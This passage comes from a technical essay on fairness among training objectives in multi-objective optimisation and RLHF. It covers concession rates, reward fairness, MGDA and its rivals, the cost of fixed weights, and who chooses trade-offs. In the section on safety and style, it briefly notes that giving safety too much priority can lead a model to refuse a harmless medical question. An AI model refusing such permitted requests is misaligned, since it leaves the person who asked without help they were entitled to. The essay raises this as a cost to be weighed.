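Averages cause a similar problem when several people each have several objectives. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the example of planning a drone's route, where a regulator cares about safety and an operator about cost. An algorithm for such problems returns a set of candidate solutions. The usual score measures how far each decision-maker's Pareto front is from the nearest candidates, then averages these distances over the decision-makers.

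In one of their examples, one set of candidates has a distance of 0.73 for both decision-makers, while another has distances of 0.14 and 1.36. The averages are 0.73 and 0.75, so the two sets look almost equally good, although the second is much worse for one decision-maker than for the other. Jain's index would show the difference, with a value of 1 for the first set and 0.60 for the second.

Zhao and colleagues measure each person's sacrifice with a concession rate:

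$$\gamma_m(x) = \frac{D_m(x)}{\Delta_m}$$

$D_m(x)$ is the distance from solution $x$ to the nearest solution that is Pareto optimal for decision-maker $m$ alone. $\Delta_m$ is the largest such distance among the solutions that are optimal for the others. A rate of 0 means no sacrifice for $m$, and a rate of 1 means the largest sacrifice that any of the others' optimal solutions would require.

The same idea applies to objectives. In the earlier table of invented models, A had the lowest helpfulness loss (0.10) and C the lowest harmlessness loss (0.10), while each had a loss of 0.90 on the other objective. If distance is measured as the difference in loss, the compromise model B, with a loss of 0.60 on each objective, has a concession rate of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for both. Model A has a rate of 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness.

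Their overall score for a set of candidates $P$ multiplies the results for the decision-makers, as in Nash's bargaining solution:

$$\Psi(P) = \prod_m \Big( C - L_m(P) - \lambda_m \sum_{x \in P} \max\big(0,\ \gamma_m(x) - \hat{\gamma}_m\big) \Big)$$

$L_m(P)$ is the distance for decision-maker $m$, and $C$ is a constant that keeps each factor positive. The last term penalizes candidates that require a concession above the threshold $\hat{\gamma}_m$, and $\lambda_m$ sets the size of the penalty. If two sets have the same total, the more balanced one has the higher product.

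The choice of $C$ can affect the comparison between sets, although Zhao and colleagues write that it does not. In their second example, one set has distances of 5.18 and 1.78 and the other has 5.42 and 0.40. Without the penalty, the first set scores higher with $C = 6$ (3.46 against 3.25) but lower with $C = 7$ (9.50 against 10.43). A larger $C$ makes the product behave more like a plain average, so anyone who reports this score should also report $C$.

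On each of twelve test problems, a method that pools everyone's objectives had the best average distance, but it had the worst average rank of four methods under the new score. The researchers had set every threshold to zero, so the score penalised any candidate that was not optimal for everyone. This penalty probably contributed more to the reversal than the multiplication did. In a test on drone routes without the penalty, ranking the methods by the product gave much the same order as ranking them by a simple sum.

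Pooling sometimes did better than specialised methods. When no solution was optimal for every decision-maker, one specialised method drifted towards a single decision-maker's preferences. On one such problem, Jain's index for the distances was 0.84 for that method and 0.94 for the pooled method.

### Rewards as a shared resource

The scores that guide training can be uneven as well. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat reward as a resource that a reward model distributes among different kinds of data. They trained an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and averaged its scores:

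| Data | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −1.39 | −2.26 |
| Harmlessness | −4.15 | −5.23 |

Within each category, the preferred replies score higher than the rejected ones, as they should. But the rejected replies in the helpfulness data score higher than the preferred replies in the harmlessness data. The Bradley–Terry loss does not prevent this, because adding the same number to the scores of both replies in a pair leaves the loss unchanged.

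To even out the rewards, Ouyang and colleagues use a family of fairness measures from network engineering:

$$f_\tau = \operatorname{sign}(1-\tau)\,\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,1-\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

A pair's margin is the preferred reply's reward minus the rejected reply's, and $p_i$ is pair $i$'s share of the total margin. With $n$ pairs, setting $\tau = -1$ in $f_\tau$ gives $n$ times Jain's index for the margins. One version of the method adds a multiple of $f_\tau$ to the training objective, and another multiplies the objective by $f_\tau$.

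The resulting reward models gave more similar scores to the two categories and were about as accurate as before (73.6% and 74.0% on the Anthropic data, against 73.8%). When applied to DPO, the first version raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected test of general answer quality, from 16.7% to 20.5%. Values of $\tau$ from −5 to 10 all improved on ordinary DPO. These gains are useful, but the test does not measure whether the model balances helpfulness and harmlessness better.

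The measure $f_\tau$ also doesn't fit the problem in the table, because it compares margins and the problem is a difference in level. The average margins are 0.87 for helpfulness and 1.08 for harmlessness, which give a Jain's index of 0.99. By that standard, the ordinary reward model was already almost perfectly fair. The measure also assumes positive numbers, but a reward model with 74% accuracy has a negative margin on about a quarter of the pairs.

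The effect of the difference in level depends on how a developer uses the rewards. If they pick the highest-scoring replies from a mixed dataset for further training, they will pick mostly helpfulness data. In reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change which reply is best. Ouyang and colleagues argue that unfair rewards make models more helpful and less harmless in both settings, but in reinforcement learning this can happen only if the reward model scores helpful replies higher than harmless ones to the same prompt.

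### Measures of the process

Measures of the process are less developed. Researchers designed most of them to control an algorithm or explain a result, and none is an accepted test of procedural fairness.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of relative training rates | Divide each objective's loss ratio by the average ratio, then take the largest minus the smallest | GradNorm uses the rates to set weights |
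| Share of harmful updates | Count the updates after which an objective's loss on held-out data is higher | No standard version |
| Share of prompts with negative covariance | Count the prompts on which replies that do well on the objective tend to have a low combined score | Diagnostic in Lu and Jiang's paper |
| Peak-to-final drop | Subtract the average of the last few evaluations from the best one | Diagnostic in the same paper |
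| Weight received | Average the objective's weight over the run | Often logged, rarely analysed |

**Training rates.** In the earlier GradNorm example, the relative rates were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the spread was 1. A large spread early in training is a sign of delay, but noisy labels can produce the same spread. In the earlier example with inconsistent honesty labels, the spread is still about 1 when the model has learned both objectives perfectly.

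**Harmful updates.** This measure is the most direct check on methods meant to guarantee a common descent direction, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues do not report it. It needs a large, fixed set of held-out examples, because with a small set, chance alone will make about half of all small updates look harmful. Adding up the increases in loss also helps, since one large harmful update can undo many small improvements. Checking whether gradients conflict takes less work, but in Lu and Jiang's runs accuracy fell even though the gradients mostly did not conflict.

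Negative covariance did not detect the declines in maths accuracy and in the coverage of news summaries. It can also appear when an objective is not declining. On the safety dataset, the covariance for harmlessness was negative on 44% of prompts, while the harmlessness score stayed at 0.999. The size of the covariance is more informative than its sign. In a run on primary-school maths problems, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 while accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90, and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off. A plot of accuracy shows this rise and levelling off more simply.

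The peak-to-final drop is biased upwards because the best of many noisy evaluations is usually a lucky one. Lu and Jiang evaluated their models every 5 steps for 315 steps. If a model's accuracy fluctuated around a constant value with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 63 evaluations would be about 0.05 above that value. That is close to the drop of 0.059 they found when accuracy was the only objective, and well below the 0.141 in joint training. Comparing the two kinds of run, as they did, largely removes the bias.

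Their full test for interference also divides the drop by the range of the scores, which can make a trivial decline look serious. On one model, a run with the method PAMA counted as interference although accuracy fell by only 0.04 and the other objectives barely changed.

**Weight received.** An objective can receive a large weight and still have little influence. In the news summaries, COVER raised coverage's share of the total weight to 68% by the end of the run, but coverage still collapsed. Multiplying each weight by the length of the objective's gradient gives a better measure of influence. In the earlier worked example, MGDA gave honesty 79% of the weight, but the helpfulness gradient was three times as long, so honesty's share of the weighted lengths was 56%. This measure still ignores the gradients' directions, so it doesn't show when two long gradients cancel.

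### A minimal set of measurements

No single number can capture all of these, and a composite score would hide the choices of scale and baseline that determine the result. A paper that claims its method treats objectives more fairly could instead report six things. Most come from logs and evaluations that a careful experiment already produces. The main extra work is a separate training run for each objective.

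| What to report | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Every objective's score for the starting model, the separate models and the joint model, in natural units | Which objectives gained, and whether the verdict depends on the baseline |
| The smallest share of single-objective gain retained, where it exists | An objective that sharing parameters has held back, which an average can hide |
| Uncertainty for the differences between methods, over both prompts and training runs | Gaps that are due to chance |
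| Each objective's score on held-out data throughout training | Delay, displacement, and declines after an early peak |
| Each objective's weight and gradient length throughout training | Whether the procedure favoured an objective, and whether a larger weight had any effect |
| How often annotators agree with one another on each objective | A low ceiling that looks like neglect |

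## What equal treatment costs and whether objectives are owed it

A developer who finds that training has neglected an objective still has to decide whether to correct this. Equal treatment can lower average performance, slow training and use more computation. It can also direct effort to an objective that cannot be improved further.

### Average performance

In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained shared networks on NYUv2 (indoor scenes), CityScapes (street scenes) and NuScenes (over 40,000 frames from self-driving cars). The table shows how much worse each shared network did, on average, than separate networks for each task. A negative number means it did better.

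| Method | NYUv2 | CityScapes | NuScenes | Seconds per step, NuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 fixed weightings | −6.7% | −1.4% | −0.4% | 0.45 |
| FairGrad | −6.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.21 |
| AutoScale | −5.7% | 0.0% | −0.4% | 0.54 |
| FAMO | −1.7% | −0.9% | 2.9% | 0.46 |
| MGDA | 0.1% | 22.9% | 5.6% | 1.16 |
| Equal weights | 1.0% | 10.6% | 1.1% | 0.45 |

On NYUv2, protecting the worst task lowered average performance only slightly. With either FairGrad or the best fixed weights, predicting the direction of surfaces was the only task that did worse in a shared network than in a separate one. The loss was 3.3% with the fixed weights and 1.0% with FairGrad, and FairGrad's average was 0.4 points worse than that of the fixed weights.

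MGDA did far worse on CityScapes. Its error in telling individual objects apart was 68% higher than a separate network's, so it lowered average performance without protecting the worst task. Its bias towards short gradients is a likely cause.

### Computation

MGDA and similar methods need a separate gradient for each objective, which takes more time and memory than ordinary training. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained a model to translate English into two languages, and using MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights on the objectives, ran at 5.5 steps per second and achieved better trade-offs between the languages. In that case, a developer would have done better to use the extra computation for a larger model.

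The extra training time grows with the number of objectives. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the 40 facial attributes in CelebA. PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient, took about 35 times as long as summing the losses. Methods that used only the gradients at a shared layer took 1.05 to 2.4 times as long as summing. On 50 simulated robot tasks, a run with summed losses took about 15 hours, while MGDA took more than a week.

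Comparing the gradients takes further computation. Park and colleagues point out that most such methods compute an inner product for every pair of gradients. That means 10 products for four objectives (counting each gradient with itself) and 820 for forty. In reinforcement learning, Lu and Jiang avoid separate gradients by reweighting the rewards before computing a single gradient.

### Slow progress and wasted effort

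The simplest way to help the worst objective is to follow the gradient of whichever loss is currently highest. Park and colleagues explain that this converges slowly because each step ignores the other objectives. Suppose there are two losses, $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The fairest point is $\theta = 0$, where both equal 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, this rule ends up alternating between about 0.05 and −0.05 indefinitely, because each step makes the other loss the higher one, whereas gradient descent on the sum converges to zero.

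MGDA tends to stop early, which can also leave losses higher than necessary. On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues found that it ended with a higher training loss than equal weights did. This is not always a disadvantage, because a model that fits its training data less closely may do better on new data.

Some of the effort put into treating objectives equally may achieve nothing. GroupDRO keeps raising the weight of an objective that has reached its irreducible loss, at the expense of objectives that could still improve. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that fixed weights can also waste effort on easy objectives that have already levelled off.

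### The case for fixed weights

Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues both argue that specialised methods offer no reliable benefit for these costs.

Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, which is to add up the losses with equal weights and use standard regularisation. No specialised method consistently did better on three image benchmarks. When they removed the regularisation on CelebA, equal weights overfitted sooner than the specialised methods, which behaved much like a penalty on large parameters. Earlier papers may therefore have mistaken an effect of regularisation for a benefit of handling conflicts. On ten robot tasks, equal weights matched the specialised methods after standard changes such as better normalisation of rewards, so the 49% success rate that Navon and colleagues reported for ordinary joint training may have been too weak a baseline for Nash-MTL.

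Xin and colleagues tuned the weights by training 54 models for each pair of languages, using nine sampling ratios and six learning rates. When translating into French and Chinese, MGDA, GradNorm and the other methods they tested only reached trade-offs that fixed ratios had also reached, and in most runs their adaptive weights barely changed. French and Romanian were a harder test, because Romanian had 0.6 million examples and French had 41 million. Sampling the two languages at roughly 30% and 70% gave the best results on both, while these methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse on new text.

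On CityScapes, one loss is about ten times as large as the other. Kurin and colleagues still found equal weights good enough, but most of the best models in Xin and colleagues' experiments were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss.

Comparisons in this field are also fragile. Xin and colleagues found that published error rates on CelebA ranged from 8.7% to 10.0% for weighted sums and from 8.3% to 10.8% for MGDA. In their own runs, learning rate and regularisation mattered much more than the choice of method.

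### The reply that weighted sums miss some trade-offs

In their 2023 paper on linear networks, Hu and colleagues reply that some balanced trade-offs can't be reached with any fixed weights. For a network whose tasks share a single hidden unit, they show that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front only if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. If each correlation is independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that this is possible is 1/2 for three tasks, 1/8 for four and 1/64 for five.

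In one experiment, models were trained to predict the forces at three joints of a robot arm. None of 100,000 random weightings of the three objectives produced a model in the balanced middle of the Pareto front, and most of the models did well on only one or two joints. MGDA did reach the middle.

A network with one hidden unit is an extreme case. Hu and colleagues do not dispute Xin and colleagues' results, and they call for a new theory of why fixed weights work so well in practice. Choosing at random between trained networks removes the limit on average losses here, as it does for language models, but each answer may then come from an unbalanced network.

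*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the trade-offs irregularly in a language model alignment task. Its own method kept the loss on a favoured objective relatively low.

### Newer evidence on both sides

The AutoScale results support fixed weights, since the best of 20 weightings had the best average on all three datasets. But the best of 20 runs looks good partly by chance, and the search is slow. One run on NuScenes takes 156 hours, so 20 take over 3,000. At the speeds in the table, the search takes 7.5 times as long as one FairGrad run.

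Yang and colleagues also compared 19 weightings and found that the ones with better averages tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. Good fixed weights therefore seem to achieve much of what balancing methods aim for, and some kinds of equal treatment may raise the average. AutoScale uses this pattern to choose weights during the first 20% of a run, then keeps them fixed, which gets close to the searched weights without a search.

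The newest evidence for adaptive methods comes from Vári-Kakas and colleagues, whose MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on every objective. They did not compare it with tuned weights, so the result does not answer Xin and colleagues. They also report results at only one learning rate, and Xin and colleagues found that the learning rate can change how methods rank.

If a developer has two objectives and enough compute for many training runs, tuning fixed weights is probably the better choice. With more objectives, the search quickly becomes impractical, since four objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 already have 286 possible combinations. An adaptive method is then useful mainly because it finds reasonable weights in one run.

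### Who could be treated unfairly

A loss function has no interests, so training cannot wrong it. If developers owe an honesty objective anything, it is because of the people it represents, such as users whom a dishonest answer would mislead. Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that preference datasets reflect annotators' demographics, their cultural context and the priorities of institutions, so a model that favours some objectives may favour some people's values. They are especially concerned about AI agents, which could act on the same imbalance repeatedly.

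Objectives correspond only loosely to people, however. A single user may want answers that are both brief and accurate, and giving up some accuracy for brevity is then an ordinary choice between one person's goals. Rawls criticised utilitarianism for treating choices between people in the same way. Fairness becomes an issue when some people gain and others lose. For example, shorter but less accurate answers may help an expert in a hurry and harm a beginner who cannot spot the mistakes. For some objectives, such as a reward for correctly formatted tags, it is hard to think of anyone who could complain if the objective were given less weight.

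Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, suggests a weaker duty, based on work by David Gray Grant and colleagues about what developers owe the people their models' decisions affect. On this view, a developer who accepts a loss of accuracy without a gain in any other goal fails to give those people due consideration. This would forbid models D and E in the earlier table of invented models, because other models dominate them. It would allow A, B and C, so it does not require equal treatment.

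### Safety and style

Even if every objective represents someone's interests, those interests may not be equally important. A clumsy sentence is a small annoyance, but instructions for making a weapon could lead to deaths. Vári-Kakas and colleagues treat equal weights as neutral for their own four objectives but acknowledge that safety might come first in other applications.

Priority can take several forms. A heavier weight still allows a large enough gain in style to outweigh a loss of safety. Absolute priority rules this out, but it also makes the smallest gain in safety worth any loss of helpfulness. Among the invented models, it would select C, which has the lowest harmlessness loss (0.10) and a helpfulness loss of 0.90. A limit avoids both problems:

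$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{help}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \le \tau$$

If $\tau$ is 0.65, this rule selects B, which has the lowest helpfulness loss of the models that meet the limit. The developer has to justify the limit. An average loss can hide rare but severe failures, so the limit should probably apply to those failures directly.

Giving safety too much priority can also cause problems. Refusing a harmless medical question can hurt the person who asked it, and a developer can label almost any preference as safety. A limit is easier to defend than a general priority because it defines how much safety is enough.

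Procedural fairness still matters when safety has priority. If safety improves slowly, equal weights may leave the model short of the safety limit, which gives the developer a reason to devote more than an equal share of the training effort to safety. That reason no longer applies once the model meets the limit with some margin.

### How to count objectives

Equal treatment also depends on what counts as one objective. Under equal weighting, duplicating one of two objectives raises its share of the total weight from 1/2 to 2/3, but it leaves MGDA's update direction unchanged.

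Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate the danger with four objectives whose gradients agree and a fifth, such as harmlessness, that conflicts. If the four share the gradient $(1, 0)$ and harmlessness has $(-0.6, 0.8)$, equal weights give the update $(0.68, 0.16)$, which raises the harmlessness loss at a rate of 0.28. With only one of the four, equal weights would give $(0.2, 0.4)$ and lower both losses at a rate of 0.2. MGDA gives $(0.2, 0.4)$ in both cases.

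Adding an exact copy of an objective doesn't change MGDA's update, a property voting theorists call independence of clones. The property doesn't hold for near copies, and MGDA also gives every objective something close to a veto. Adding an objective can never increase the gain that MGDA guarantees to all of them, and an objective with a gradient exactly opposed to another's stops training completely. Capping each objective's weight, as Hu and colleagues proposed in 2026, weakens this veto but makes copies matter again. With a cap of 0.4, one honesty objective can get at most 40% of the weight, but two copies can together get 80%.

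A developer could instead group overlapping objectives and divide one share among them. Correlations can help identify overlaps but cannot prove them, because objectives such as honesty and truthfulness may agree on most of the data and still protect users from different harms.

### Equal say for incomparable scales

Moral philosophers face a similar problem. Suppose someone is unsure whether to believe a theory that counts lives saved or one that counts rights violations. The theories have no common unit, so adding up their verdicts favours whichever one happens to use larger numbers.

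Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, propose scaling the theories so that their scores have equal variance across the options. If theory $i$ gives option $x$ the score $u_i(x)$, with average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the person chooses the option that maximises

$$\sum_i p_i\, \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

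where $p_i$ is how likely the person thinks theory $i$ is to be true. They defend equal variance as the best way to give every theory an equal say. A simpler method sets the gap between each theory's best and worst options to 1, but a single extreme option can then shrink a theory's influence on every other choice.

Reinforcement learning methods that standardise each reward separately use the same formula, with sampled replies as the options. This removes arbitrary units, but the result depends on which replies are sampled. For a pass-or-fail reward with a failure rate of $q$, the standardised gap between passing and failing is $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. If half of all replies are unhelpful, the gap for helpfulness is 2. The gap for safety is about 10 if 1% of replies are dangerous and about 32 if 0.1% are. The penalty for a dangerous reply therefore roughly triples when the rate falls from 1% to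 0.1%, although the harm the reply could do has not changed. If a sample contains no dangerous replies, the formula is undefined.

Equal variance also ignores differences in what is at stake. If all replies have nearly the same style, standardising magnifies tiny differences in style, which then compete with serious differences in safety. Measuring the variance over a much wider range of replies would reduce this problem, but the developer would have to decide which replies to include and how to weight them.

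Equal variance also does not solve the counting problem. In moral philosophy, the probabilities assigned to theories solve it. Someone who distinguishes two versions of a theory divides its probability between them, so its total influence stays the same. Training objectives have no such probabilities, so the developer has to choose the weights.

### Setting priorities before or after the search

Champion asks when and how to apply those weights. A decision-maker can state preferences before the search or choose from its results afterwards. Separately, the search can use priorities to aim at a particular trade-off, which Champion calls biased, or run without them, which she calls unbiased.

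| | Preferences stated before | Choice made afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased search** | Train with one set of weights | Train with many sets of weights, then choose a model |
| **Unbiased search** | Map the Pareto front, then apply a rule fixed in advance | Map the Pareto front, then choose a model |

Champion argues that biased and unbiased searches both reliably find Pareto optimal models, so the choice between them has to rest on values other than finding good trade-offs. A biased search is more efficient if the developer needs only one model. An unbiased search maps the Pareto front more efficiently and in finer detail, which gives the decision-maker more precise control, and it is easier to update when new data arrive. If the decision-maker has clear requirements, it makes sense to state them in advance. Otherwise, seeing the options first can help, for instance by showing a point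 on the front beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another.

Her main evidence is an experiment by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente on predicting income accurately and fairly, a convex problem where each kind of search did better on some parts of the front. Champion acknowledges that on non-convex problems, the same researchers could not get good enough fronts from the biased method to compare the two. Her claim that both are reliable is therefore less secure for neural networks.

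Choosing afterwards is also much harder for large language models, because every option on the front may require another training run. *SURF* (2026) points out that MGDA and similar methods typically return only one model per run. That model reflects a preference even though nobody stated one. On Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled and MGDA-Normalised each did better on different objectives, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms. Champion uses "unbiased" only to mean that the search has no stated priorities, which does not imply that the result is neutral.

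### Who should choose the weights

If no formula is neutral, the legitimacy of the weights may have to come from whoever chooses them. On this view, a developer should state what trade-off the model is meant to make, give reasons that the people affected could assess, and change the trade-off if their objections are good. An uneven trade-off could then be fair. For example, a charity might accept slower and longer answers from its medical chatbot to get fewer dangerous mistakes, and this would not be unfair merely because brevity got less weight. Equal weights would lack this justification if the developer had never thought about them.

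This view makes the choice of algorithm secondary, which fits Xin and colleagues' results. When they scored translations with 90% of the weight on French, MGDA did better than GradNorm and PCGrad, but with equal weights on French and Chinese, it did worse than both. A developer cannot tell which method is best before deciding how much each language matters.

However, an accountable choice of weights, even one debated in public, achieves little if training does not carry it out. Equal coefficients still favoured helpfulness in the first toy network, and in Chen and colleagues' summarisation experiments, an objective with a weight of 0.2 generally got worse under a weighted loss.

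It would be better to hold people accountable for which results they choose, such as how much accuracy the model may lose in return for shorter answers, and to let engineers adjust the coefficients until the model achieves those results. An algorithm that speeds up a slow objective is then justified if it brings the model closer to the agreed trade-off, even if it treats the objectives unequally during training.
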